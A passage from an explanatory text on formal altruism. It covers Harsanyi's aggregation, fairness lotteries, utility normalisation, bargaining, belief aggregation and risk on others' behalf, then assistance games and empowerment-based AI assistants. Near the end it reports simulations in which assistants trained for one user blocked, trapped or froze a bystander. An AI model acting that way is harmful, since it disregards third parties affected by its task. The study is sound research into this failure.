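In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's article, Diamond (1967) challenged the assumption that the altruist maximises expected utility. Epstein and Segal (1992) describe his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. An agent has one indivisible good to give away, and two people have equal claims to it. The agent can give the good to one of them or toss a fair coin to decide between them.

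Suppose an altruist can either give a good to Bob or toss a coin to decide whether Bob or someone else gets it. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, giving it to Bob yields utilities of 1 and 0, and tossing the coin yields expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Both sums are 1, so Harsanyi's altruist is indifferent. Any expected utility maximiser who doesn't mind which of the two people gets the good must also be indifferent to tossing the coin, even though many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

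Epstein and Segal drop this requirement for the altruist but keep it for the beneficiaries. They assume that if the altruist ranks two options equally, but some people prefer one and some the other, the altruist strictly prefers an even chance of each to either option for certain. With a few other conditions, this makes the altruist's ranking a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, so it can include products of them. In the simplest two-person case, the altruist multiplies the two expected utilities. The toss then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and giving the good to Bob scores 1 × 0 = 0.

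Harsanyi replied in 1975 by asking why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If random allocation were valuable in itself, shuffling everybody's genes at random would seem to be an improvement, and few people think it would be. Critics also point out that an agent with a reason to toss the coin seems to have the same reason to toss it again once Bob has won, and so on forever.

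Epstein and Segal argue that a consistent agent takes into account the chances people have already had. In their example, an agent has one treatment, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money to divide between Bob and Carol. One unit is worth 2 to a person, and both are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the treatment and give each person one unit of money. Suppose Bob wins. If the agent then ignores the chance Carol had and just multiplies their utilities, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, but giving Carol all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30, so it would break its promise to Bob. To avoid this, the agent has to add 12 times Bob's utility and 2 times Carol's to the product. The plan then scores 172 and the change scores 156. The 12 and the 2 are the utilities Carol and Bob would have had if Carol had won, so the agent is still judging the whole plan, including the outcome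 that didn't happen.

This stops the endless tossing, but makes the agent's choice depend on when its record of past chances begins. If the record begins today, Bob and Carol may have equal claims, and the agent should toss a coin. If it begins before they were born, one of them may already have had the better chance in nature's lottery. Epstein and Segal leave the starting time open, so their model gives no definite answer to Harsanyi's question about that lottery.

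An agent can also keep to expected utility and describe the outcomes in more detail, as with Ann's promise. "Bob gets it after a fair draw" and "Bob gets it because the agent picked him" are then different outcomes, and the agent may prefer the first. If losing a fair draw is better for Carol than being passed over, her utility already includes the difference, so Harsanyi's sum can include it too. If neither she nor Bob cares how the recipient is chosen, an agent that prefers a fair draw to another process with the same odds violates the Pareto principle.

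### Equal ranges and equal variance

Some methods derive the weights from the utilities. *Relative utilitarianism* rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them up. Bob's and Carol's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling doesn't change them.

Another method, which Owen Cotton-Barratt has defended, gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers are spread around their average. The agent does this by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If all four options count equally, Bob's standard deviation is 0.426 and Carol's is 0.5. Bob's is smaller because three of his four utilities are close together.

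| | Option a | Option b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 | b |
| Equal variance | 1/0.426 + 0 = 2.35 | 0.05/0.426 + 1/0.5 = 2.12 | a |

Each method applies the same procedure to Bob and Carol, yet the two methods lead to opposite choices. Each choice also depends on options the agent would never take, as the Borda agent's choice of holiday did.

Suppose the agent could also set off late and drive Bob to the concert after it has started. This gives Bob 0.95 and Carol 0, so it is worse than option a for Bob and no better for Carol. Adding this option raises Bob's standard deviation to 0.470 and lowers Carol's to 0.490. Under equal variance, option a now scores 2.13 and option b scores 2.15, so the agent switches to b.

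Now suppose the option added to the original four is instead to ring Carol's doorbell at dawn and go home, which gives Bob 0 and Carol −0.1. Carol's utilities now span 1.1 instead of 1. After rescaling, option a gives her 0.1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.09 and option b still gives her 1. Under equal ranges, option a scores 1.09 and option b scores 1.05, so the agent switches to option a.

The usual way to stop the weights depending on the list is to calculate them once, from a fixed list of everything that could happen. Under equal ranges, the weights then depend on each person's most extreme outcomes. If some remote catastrophe has a utility of −99 for Carol, her range is 100 and going to the match adds only 0.01 to her score. If Bob has no such extreme outcome, his newspaper adds 0.05 to his score, five times as much as the match adds to hers. Equal variance is less sensitive to a single extreme, but someone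 has to decide how much each possible outcome counts, including how many versions of the concert belong on the list.

People can also gain by lying. Under equal ranges, Bob can report that the newspaper is worth nothing to him, which turns his loss into a tie. Under equal variance, Carol can pretend to have no interest in c. Her standard deviation then falls to 0.433, which raises the score of b to 2.43, higher than that of Bob's concert.

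The deeper problem is that neither method accounts for how much is at stake for each person. If an agent's only options are to give Bob his favourite jam or to give Carol a painkiller, both methods produce a tie. Giving everyone an equal say is reasonable when friends vote on a restaurant, but an altruist wants to know who would benefit more.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, rescale utility functions for a purpose that avoids this problem. They study machines that act on behalf of different people, and measure how closely each machine's preferences match those of its own user. They subtract a constant from each utility function and divide the result by a measure of its size, noting that there are many ways to choose the constant and the measure. This comparison doesn't depend on whether Bob's preferences are stronger than Carol's.

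In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends measuring what is at stake for each person in units of the smallest increase in happiness that the person can notice, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. If choosing a over b would raise Bob's happiness by 12 noticeable steps and lower Carol's by 30, the agent chooses b. This suits a hedonist measure, but leaves out desires for things a person will never experience. It also assumes that one noticeable step is worth the same to everybody, so a person who notices finer differences counts for more.

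### Bargaining

Bargaining theory is about what two people would agree on if each could refuse. John Nash's 1950 solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two people's gains in utility, measured from what each would get with no agreement. Doubling Bob's utilities doubles every product, so the same agreement is chosen, and nobody has to decide how his units compare with Carol's.

Suppose the agent stays at home (option d) if Bob and Carol reach no agreement. If they can agree on a lottery, the Nash solution is a 47% chance of a and a 53% chance of b, which gives Bob an expected utility of 0.50 and Carol 0.53. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival solution, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain. Here that is a 49% chance of a, which gives each an expected utility of 0.51.

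Both solutions therefore share the afternoon between the friends, whereas equal ranges and equal variance each gave one friend everything but a newspaper. But both solutions depend on what would happen without an agreement. Suppose Bob can credibly threaten to ruin Carol's weekend if they don't agree, leaving her at −2 and himself at 0. Then a scores 1 × 2 = 2 and b scores 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. No lottery does better than a, so Bob gets his concert for certain. This may be a good prediction of what bargainers do, but it is a bad rule for an altruist, who has no reason to help Bob more just because he can hurt Carol.

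One could rule out threats by fixing the no-agreement outcome in advance, for example as whatever happens if the agent does nothing. But an agent that maximises the product would still prefer a lottery between two options to either option itself, as Epstein and Segal's altruist does, and this preference conflicts with expected utility theory.

### Being Bob or being Carol

Another approach compares Bob and Carol directly, by asking which of them one would rather be. An *extended preference* is a preference between being one person, with that person's situation and tastes, and being another person, with theirs. For example, someone might prefer being Carol at the match to being Bob at the concert. If these preferences include preferences over gambles and meet the conditions of expected utility theory, a single utility scale applies to both people.

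Suppose a judge considers being Bob at home and being Carol at home equally good. The judge also considers being Bob at the concert exactly as good as an even chance of being Carol at the match or Carol at home. Bob's concert is then worth 0.5 on Carol's scale, so the agent should halve all of Bob's utilities. Option a scores 0.5 and option b scores 0.025 + 1 = 1.025, so the agent chooses b.

Harsanyi used such preferences in his *Impartial Observer Theorem*. The observer assumes an equal chance of being each person, and must use Bob's own ranking when comparing two situations for Bob. An observer who maximises expected utility then ranks outcomes by the average of everyone's utilities. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that this follows "without any additional ethical postulates", so the equal weights come from the equal chance of being anyone.

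Mongin and Pivato describe several difficulties with these comparisons. The observer has to know what it is like to have another person's preferences, and nobody can take on all of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's. An observer who gives up all their own preferences also seems to give up their identity, so it is unclear who is judging. But if observers keep some of their own preferences, they might judge differently from one another. One could treat being Bob at the concert as equivalent to a 50% chance of being Carol at the match, and another to a 90% chance. Observers may also differ in how cautious they are about gambles between lives.

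John Rawls rejected the equal chances as well, and argued that people who don't know who they will be would choose his rule of putting the worst off first. If observers instead form their own probabilities, there can be as many rankings as observers. The economist Edi Karni developed a version of this approach that, according to Mongin and Pivato, gives everyone's utilities a range from 0 to 1. An argument about impartiality can therefore lead to equal ranges, but equal ranges still favour an extreme preference over a mild one only when the list of outcomes includes some that reveal the difference.

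Extended preferences still compare what matters to an altruist, which is what each outcome is like for the people in it. But the result depends on the judge, so whoever defines the goal has to specify whose extended preferences the agent uses.

### Equal treatment, priority and the agent's own share

Suppose we know how to compare Bob's welfare with Carol's, including their levels of welfare. The agent still needs answers to three questions. Does it matter which beneficiary gets a benefit? Does a benefit matter more if it goes to someone who is badly off? And how much does the agent's own welfare count?

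Formal impartiality concerns only which beneficiary gets the benefit. It requires the agent to be indifferent when people swap welfare levels and nothing else changes, so an outcome with Bob at 9 and Carol at 1 must be as good as one with Bob at 1 and Carol at 9. Economists call this condition anonymity. An agent that adds up welfare but counts Carol's double violates it, because it scores the first outcome 11 and the second 19. Many very different rules satisfy anonymity, as the outcomes P and Q from earlier show.

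| Rule | P: Bob 9, Carol 1 | Q: Bob 5, Carol 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10 | 9 | P |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 4.24 | Q |
| Welfare of the worst off | 1 | 4 | Q |
| Welfare of the best off | 9 | 5 | P |

A rule that counts only the welfare of the best-off person is impartial, since it applies in the same way whoever that person is, but few people would call it altruistic.

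The sum of square roots is an example of *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the sum, while raising someone from 8 to 9 adds 0.17. The extra weight depends on a person's level of welfare, so Bob would get it if he were the one at 1. A dollar usually raises a poor person's welfare by more than a rich person's, so even an agent that maximises total welfare has a reason to give money to the poor. A prioritarian also gives more weight to the worse-off person's gain when two people would gain equal amounts of welfare.

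Harsanyi's assumptions limit how an agent can give priority to the worse off. Suppose Bob can have either a welfare of 4.5 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 1, and a gamble is better for him whenever his average welfare is higher. This gamble is better for him, since it averages 5. But a prioritarian who maximises the expected sum of the square roots of people's welfare refuses it on his behalf, because the square root of 4.5 is 2.12 and the gamble's average square root is 2. Nobody else is affected, so this violates the Pareto principle. The conflict disappears if Bob is as cautious as the agent, but then his utility is the square root of his welfare, and the agent is adding up utilities as Harsanyi's altruist does. Sen and Harsanyi disagreed about which scale to call welfare, and that choice determines whether to call this agent a prioritarian or a utilitarian.

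How much weight the agent can give its own welfare depends on whether the agent is one of the people who can swap places. If the swaps cover only Bob and Carol, the agent can be impartial between them and still count its own welfare a hundred times as much as either's. If the swaps include the agent, it has to be impartially benevolent, counting its own welfare the same as anyone else's. Even a heavy weight on its own welfare protects the agent less as the number of beneficiaries grows. With a weight of 100 on itself and 1 on everyone else, an agent that adds up weighted welfare will give up one unit of its own welfare to provide one unit each for 101 strangers.

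## Acting for others under uncertainty

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the altruist and all the beneficiaries use the same probabilities. But people often want the same things and disagree about how to get them, so an agent acting for them has to decide whose beliefs to use, how cautious to be on their behalf, and what to do when it doesn't know what they want.

### Two duellists

Hugo and Ivan have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. Winning is worth 5 to each man, losing is worth −20, and calling the duel off is worth 0. Each is 90% sure that he will win, so each expects

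0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5.

Both men prefer the duel, so by the Pareto principle an agent that cares about both should prefer it too. But if the agent weighs them equally, the winner's 5 and the loser's −20 add up to −15 whoever wins, so the duel isn't worth fighting whatever each man's probability of winning.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel like this one, with slightly different numbers, to argue that an agent need not follow a unanimous preference that rests on contradictory beliefs. Hugo and Ivan each want to fight only if they think their own chance of winning is above 80%. They can't both have a chance that high, so if both want to fight, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

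Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity *spurious* when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and habits to replace a way of life they think backward. The rest love that way of life, and expect so little traffic that the bridge will add some convenience and change nothing else. Mongin argues that an organisation offering to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build it. In his view, a bare preference gives an observer no reason to do anything, and the reasons behind these preferences conflict. That conflict doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea either.

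Spurious unanimity is easy to produce. Suppose Ann wants a holiday by the sea and Carl wants one in the mountains. Ann thinks the local football team will probably win on Saturday, and Carl thinks it probably won't. Both will then prefer "the sea if the team wins, the mountains if it doesn't" to the reverse. Mongin shows that in the standard model of choice under uncertainty, such cases exist whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote for a two-thirds rule because each side believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

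### One belief for the agent

An agent that maximises expected utility needs a single set of probabilities. Let p be its probability that Hugo wins, and let it give Hugo's utility a weight of 1 and Ivan's a weight of w. The duel is then worth

5p − 20(1 − p) + w × (5(1 − p) − 20p).

If w is between 1/4 and 4, this is never positive, whatever p is. The agent can agree with the two men only if it gives one of them more than four times the other's weight and shares that man's confidence.

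Mongin proved a general version of this result in 1995. Under some technical conditions, an agent whose own preferences are consistent cannot obey the full Pareto principle when people differ in both their beliefs and their tastes. If the agent only has to follow strict preferences that everyone shares, it must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Mongin reports that most writers respond by keeping consistency and giving up the Pareto principle.

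Gilboa and colleagues give up only part of it. Their *restricted Pareto condition* applies to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the agent must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the agent's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with the second set of weights adding up to 1. (Further conditions are needed to make all the weights positive.)

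The rule about agreed probabilities also determines what the agent should believe when people disagree, and the first step of the proof shows how. Suppose everybody thinks that some event has a 50% chance, and take two outcomes that the agent doesn't rank equally. One plan produces the first outcome if the event happens and the second if it doesn't, and another plan does the reverse. Everybody is indifferent between the plans, since each outcome has a 50% chance under both. The agent must therefore be indifferent too, which is possible only if it also gives the event a 50% chance. Gilboa and colleagues extend this to show that the agent's probability for any event depends only on everyone else's probabilities for it and preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum of those probabilities.

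With equal weights, the agent averages Hugo's belief that he has a 90% chance of beating Ivan with Ivan's belief that Hugo has a 10% chance. It puts each man's chance of winning at 50% and expects each to lose 7.5, so it prefers that they stay at home.

Gilboa and colleagues use another example, in the paper's 2001 working version, to answer the objection that this is paternalistic because both men want to fight. Mary loves coffee and reaches for the left cup, believing that the coffee is in it. Everyone else is sure that the left cup holds tea, and doesn't mind which cup she takes. Mary prefers the left cup and nobody objects, so by the Pareto principle she should have it. But a friend who cares about Mary would hand her the right cup, or tell her that the left one holds tea. Correcting her mistaken belief doesn't override her wish for coffee. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's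 agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that anyone should stop it. An agent that knew the odds could start by sharing them with Hugo and Ivan.

If we require full agreement on probabilities, we also disregard many good bargains between people who disagree a little. Suppose Carl insures his house with Ann. He puts the chance of a fire at 3% and she puts it at 1%, but both would still want the deal if they agreed on 2%. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose counting a unanimous preference when some shared belief could justify it for everyone involved. This test would count the preference for the insurance deal but not the one for the duel.

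### When everyone is missing something

People can also agree about the probabilities and all be wrong, because each lacks information that somebody else has. In Mongin's example, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones, and two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. The question is whether the number of white balls drawn is even.

Suppose that 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each reasons that the number of white balls drawn is even only if the other person's ball is also white, so each gives a probability of 10%. An agent that averages their probabilities also gets 10%. But someone who knows how the draw works can infer from the answers that both people drew white balls, so the number is even and the right probability is 100%. The two people would also work this out if they heard each other's answers.

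The restricted Pareto condition also has the problem that Mongin and Pivato call *complementary ignorance*. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) illustrates it with bets on horses. In a simple version, one of three horses will win. Ann knows that it won't be horse 1, Carl knows that it won't be horse 2, and each thinks the two remaining horses equally likely. Both give horse 3 a 50% chance, so both are indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet on the other two together. The restricted condition requires the agent to be indifferent as well, even though what Ann and Carl know together implies that horse 3 will win.

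A geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, gets this case right. Horses 1 and 2 are each given a probability of zero by at least one person, so their products are zero and horse 3 gets all the probability. The geometric average doesn't help with the urn, where both people say 10% and the average is also 10%.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, conclude that no single theorem should settle both what a group believes and how it weighs its members, because the first is a question of evidence and the second is one of ethics. Different ways of combining beliefs also suit different situations. They derive a weighted sum of utilities from a weaker Pareto condition that puts no constraint on the group's beliefs.

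Separating people's preferences from their beliefs seems right for an altruistic agent. Ann's preferences matter because the agent is trying to help Ann, but her opinion about a horse is useful only as evidence about the horse. The agent should learn from what she knows, but it has no reason to average her guesses with everyone else's.

### Whose caution

People who agree about the probabilities and about how good each outcome would be can still disagree about which risks to take. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines a patient who values every year of life equally and has to choose between two treatments. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten her life by two years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all.

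On average Treatment 2 costs 1.8 years, so a patient who wants as many years as possible on average chooses it. A more cautious patient chooses Treatment 1, and many decision theorists think both choices are rational. Assume that she would otherwise live another 20 years. Expected utility theory can represent her caution with a utility function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root of her remaining years:

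- Treatment 1: √18 = 4.24
- Treatment 2: 0.9 × √20 + 0.1 × √2 = 4.17

Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory leaves the years as they are and changes the weight on the chance of doing better than the worst case. If the patient squares that chance, Treatment 2 is worth 2 + 0.9² × 18 = 16.6 years to her, less than the certain 18. The theory drops one of expected utility theory's consistency conditions, so an agent that follows it is not rational in the strict sense.

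Thoma distinguishes three views of how an agent should choose on this patient's behalf. On the *permissive* view, the agent may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including its own. On the *required* view, it must apply one particular attitude to everyone, such as neutrality or caution. On the *deferential* view, it must apply the patient's own attitude if it can find out what that is.

Buchak thinks we should defer to a patient's attitude to risk when we know it, because it helps determine which gambles are in her interest. Others defend deference by appealing to her autonomy. Nicholas Makins (2023) argues that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes, according to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*. Luc Bovens rejects full deference. He thinks it is reasonable to choose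 more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, since the person choosing has to answer for a bad result. Thoma replies that if this responsibility lets the agent depart from the other person's attitude to risk, it is unclear why the agent may only be more cautious and never bolder.

The way people actually choose for others doesn't support deference. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), which found little relation between what people predicted others would choose and what they chose on those others' behalf. People sometimes took less risk for others than for themselves, and sometimes more.

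### Does a cautious person want a cautious agent?

According to Thoma, the case for deference depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose an agent gives the cautious patient Treatment 2, and she loses no years. If she valued certainty for its own sake, the agent deprived her of something she valued, even though the gamble paid off. In that case, the usual reasons for respecting her wishes about outcomes also apply to her wishes about chances.

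But her caution may only be her way of pursuing more years. In that case she got what she wanted, though in a way she wouldn't have chosen. Thoma compares this with a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. Someone who brings the shopper the one on the right does nothing wrong to them. Caution might matter more to people than such a habit, perhaps as part of their character, but a cautious person may still be glad to have a lawyer who takes risks.

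Deferring to several people at once can also conflict with other aims. Suppose Ann and Carl both like taking risks. Under one policy, each of them gets 10.5 more years of life. Under another, a coin toss decides which of them gets 20 more years and which gets none. Both prefer the coin toss, but the first policy is certain to produce more years in total (21 instead of 20) and to share them equally. Thoma describes a result by Nissan-Rozen and Fiat (2021), based on conflicts of this kind, that gives some support for sometimes applying a single risk attitude, either neutral or cautious, to everyone.

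Deference seems most convincing when the agent is making a choice that would normally be the patient's, especially if she has left instructions. It also makes a goal easier to write, because a utility function based on her choices between gambles already reflects her caution, and the writer doesn't have to specify a separate attitude to risk.

When the patient's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak thinks the agent should apply the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She argues that no reasonable person could complain that the agent had been too careful. Thoma notes that this argument needs some justification for treating excessive caution and excessive boldness differently. If an agent makes the choice separately for 1,000 patients and always picks Treatment 1, the cautious option, the patients lose 2,000 years of life in total, compared with about 1,800 under Treatment 2.

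Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that taking a bigger risk for someone is easier to justify when all their options are bad. Suppose a decent life starts at a welfare of 50, and a patient can have either 30 for certain or a gamble with a 40% chance of 60 and a 60% chance of 5. The gamble averages 27, so risk-neutral and risk-averse agents would both refuse it. But it is her only chance of a decent life, and an agent that took it could give her that reason even if it failed. Thoma reports that Julian Jonker takes the opposite view, seeing vulnerability as an especially strong reason for caution.

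### When the agent doesn't know what someone wants

Omar's preference function specified what to choose for each ranking Lena might have, but not what to do when he was unsure which one she had. Researchers in artificial intelligence model this problem as an *assistance game*, which goes back to a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. In the game, a person and an agent try to maximise the same utility function, but only the person knows what it is.

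*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) has a recent formal definition. An assistance game consists of

- the possible states of the world, and the actions open to the person and to the agent;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after their actions;
- a set of possible goals, usually written θ, and a shared reward that depends on the state, the actions and θ;
- starting probabilities for the state and for θ, whose true value only the person observes;
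- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

The agent updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes' theorem as it watches the person act. What it should infer depends on how she chooses her actions. Suppose she wants one of two shapes built from blocks. If she is only trying to build it, her first block may fit both shapes and reveal nothing. If she also wants to show the agent what she has in mind, she can start with a block that fits only one of them.

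Suppose Omar is now booking a holiday just for Lena and is 60% sure that she prefers the mountains to the sea. The right holiday is worth 10 to her and the wrong one −10. If he books the mountains, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If he asks first, he can book the right holiday for certain. The time and bother of the question reduce her payoff by 1, which gives 10 − 1 = 9. He should therefore ask. Booking without asking would be better only if he were more than 95% sure which holiday was right.

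Whether he should ask depends on these numbers. If the holidays mattered a tenth as much, booking would be worth 0.2 and asking would be worth 1 − 1 = 0, so he should book. If Lena's answers were right only 80% of the time, asking would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, which is still more than the 2 from booking. And if she could correct a wrong booking, losing only 2 in total value, booking immediately would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than asking.

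These sums depend on comparing how much the choice would matter to Lena if she loved the mountains with how much it would matter if she loved the sea. Suppose it would matter three times as much if she preferred the sea, so that the right holiday would then be worth 30 and the wrong one −30. Choosing the mountains without asking her is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 and choosing the sea is worth 6, so the sea is the better choice even though she probably prefers the mountains. An assistance game settles such comparisons in advance, because its reward function puts every possible goal on one scale. Someone still has to choose that scale, as they do when comparing different people.

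### Asking or acting in practice

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant called REVOIR that makes this kind of calculation. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The program then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how well it could act after hearing them, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

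Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences and on answering ambiguous questions. Another language model played the user and had access to the user's true preferences. For realism, the assistant's own model of the user differed from this simulated user. In the household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, while an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked.

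In a version of the question-answering task where users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no advantage, as when Lena could cheaply change her booking. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and generally asked less the more they reasoned. The results don't show how well the method works with people, whose answers may be less clear than a simulated user's.

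The experiment also compared REVOIR with assistants that ask whichever question reduces their uncertainty most. Such an assistant can waste questions. If Lena's favourite colour is equally likely to be any of 16, asking about it removes more uncertainty than asking about mountains or sea, but the answer doesn't help Omar book a holiday.

Assistance games become much harder when there are many possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant that can't see the plans helps a person build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft. A standard learning method could easily build a house when it knew the design, but struggled to help when it didn't. *AssistanceZero* showed that such games are solvable, but a helpful assistant also needs an accurate model of how people respond to it, so the limits on inferring preferences from behaviour apply here too. The definition of an assistance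 game also treats θ as fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes what people want.

### Widening someone's choices

An agent can also help people without working out what they want, by giving them more choices. In 2022 Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques trained one agent to increase the number of choices open to another. They measured those choices using only the states the second agent could reach.

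A related measure, *empowerment*, is about how much a person's actions influence what happens. The version that most recent work uses is

E(s) = I(A; S_H | S₀ = s).

Here s is the present state, A is the person's next H actions, and S_H is the state of the world after those actions. I stands for *mutual information*, which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S_H.

Suppose Nora stands in a corridor with four open doors, each leading to a different room, and is equally likely to go through any of them. An observer who doesn't know her choice faces four equally likely results, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing her choice removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If someone locks three of the doors, leaving only one she can use, her empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if a machine carries her to a random room whatever she does, because she could still end up in any of the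 four rooms but her choice doesn't affect which one.

The original definition of empowerment used the highest value that any way of choosing actions could produce, while the version above uses the person's actual behaviour. If Nora always goes to the kitchen, her empowerment under this version is 0 even when all the doors are open.

*AvE* (2020) combined this measure with the usual training of an assistant, and its authors believed this was the first successful use of empowerment to assist real people. Vivek Myers and colleagues later developed an approximation for complicated environments in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). This work considered only an assistant and one person, without anyone else whom the assistance might affect.

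### More power for one, less for another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their simulations, a user and a bystander move around a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. Each gets a point for reaching a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. An assistant can move boxes to clear a path or block one. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective took the bystander into account.

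The experiments tested four sets of abilities on 100 random layouts each. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Helps with inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
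| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two kinds of assistant in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but those in the last two are not. Some assistants that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

The freezing result shows that inferring goals can be worse for bystanders than maximising empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to interfere.

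The researchers also trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried this on 110 layouts, including 106 where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new goal increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum also requires a weight for each person. Yang and colleagues used equal weights and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

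These results come from small artificial grids, and the percentages would probably differ elsewhere. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the grid. If two people want the same meeting room, an assistant that keeps it free for one of them takes a choice away from the other.

### When more choice is no benefit

Extra options are often good for people. Suppose Nora can choose between tea, worth 4 to her, and coffee, worth 6. If someone also offers her juice, she can still have coffee, so she can't do worse than 6. This assumes that she chooses well, that choosing is no burden to her, that nobody else behaves differently because of the new option, and that she cares only about what she ends up with. If any of these assumptions fails, more choice can be bad for her.

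Having more options can make a person worse off. She may choose badly. Someone trying to give up smoking may give in if there are cigarettes in the house, and could reasonably ask the agent to take them away. Choosing can also take more effort than it is worth, for example if someone has to read about 200 nearly identical pension plans. An option can also attract threats. Giving a cashier the key to the safe lets her open it, but also makes her a better target for robbers. Finally, someone who has to decide which of two relatives gets the only treatment might much prefer that a doctor decide.

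Even when all the assumptions hold, an extra option may be worthless. If juice is worth 1 to Nora, offering it doesn't help her. The empowerment formula doesn't account for this because it measures how many different things she can bring about, not how much she wants them. Suppose she is in a closed corridor, and an agent can open either the kitchen door or the doors to three broom cupboards. If staying where she is counts as an option, and she is equally likely to take any option, the kitchen gives her 1 bit of empowerment and the cupboards give her 2. But if there is a 90% chance that she wants food and a 10% chance that she wants a broom, and getting what she wants is worth 10 to her, the kitchen has an expected value of 9 and the cupboards only 1.

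The formula can also make an agent hold people back. If Nora wants to sit in a small room with only one way out, an agent maximising her empowerment would rather keep her in a corridor with many doors. The formula also gives no reason to help someone who can't act at all. Pain relief for the patient who is awake but paralysed during surgery wouldn't change what her actions can bring about, so it wouldn't increase her empowerment.

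Weighting options by how likely people are to want them would fix the kitchen case, but then the agent has to estimate what people want after all. Rough estimates are often enough, because money, free time and good health help people with very different goals. An agent can provide these without knowing whether someone would rather go to the mountains or the sea.

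## Turning the goal into choices when others also act

An agent with $1,000 to give the Diaz family may not know whether their aunt will send money too. It can assign a probability to her choice, as it would to tomorrow's weather. This is harder if she is also trying to help and is guessing what the agent will do. The agent also has to know whether it wants the family to do well or wants to be the one who helps them.

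### Wanting the world to go well and wanting to make a difference

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call an agent purely benevolent if it prefers one option to another exactly when the first is better. People often describe their altruism instead as a wish to make the biggest difference they can. These two goals can lead to different choices. In one of the paper's examples, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer.

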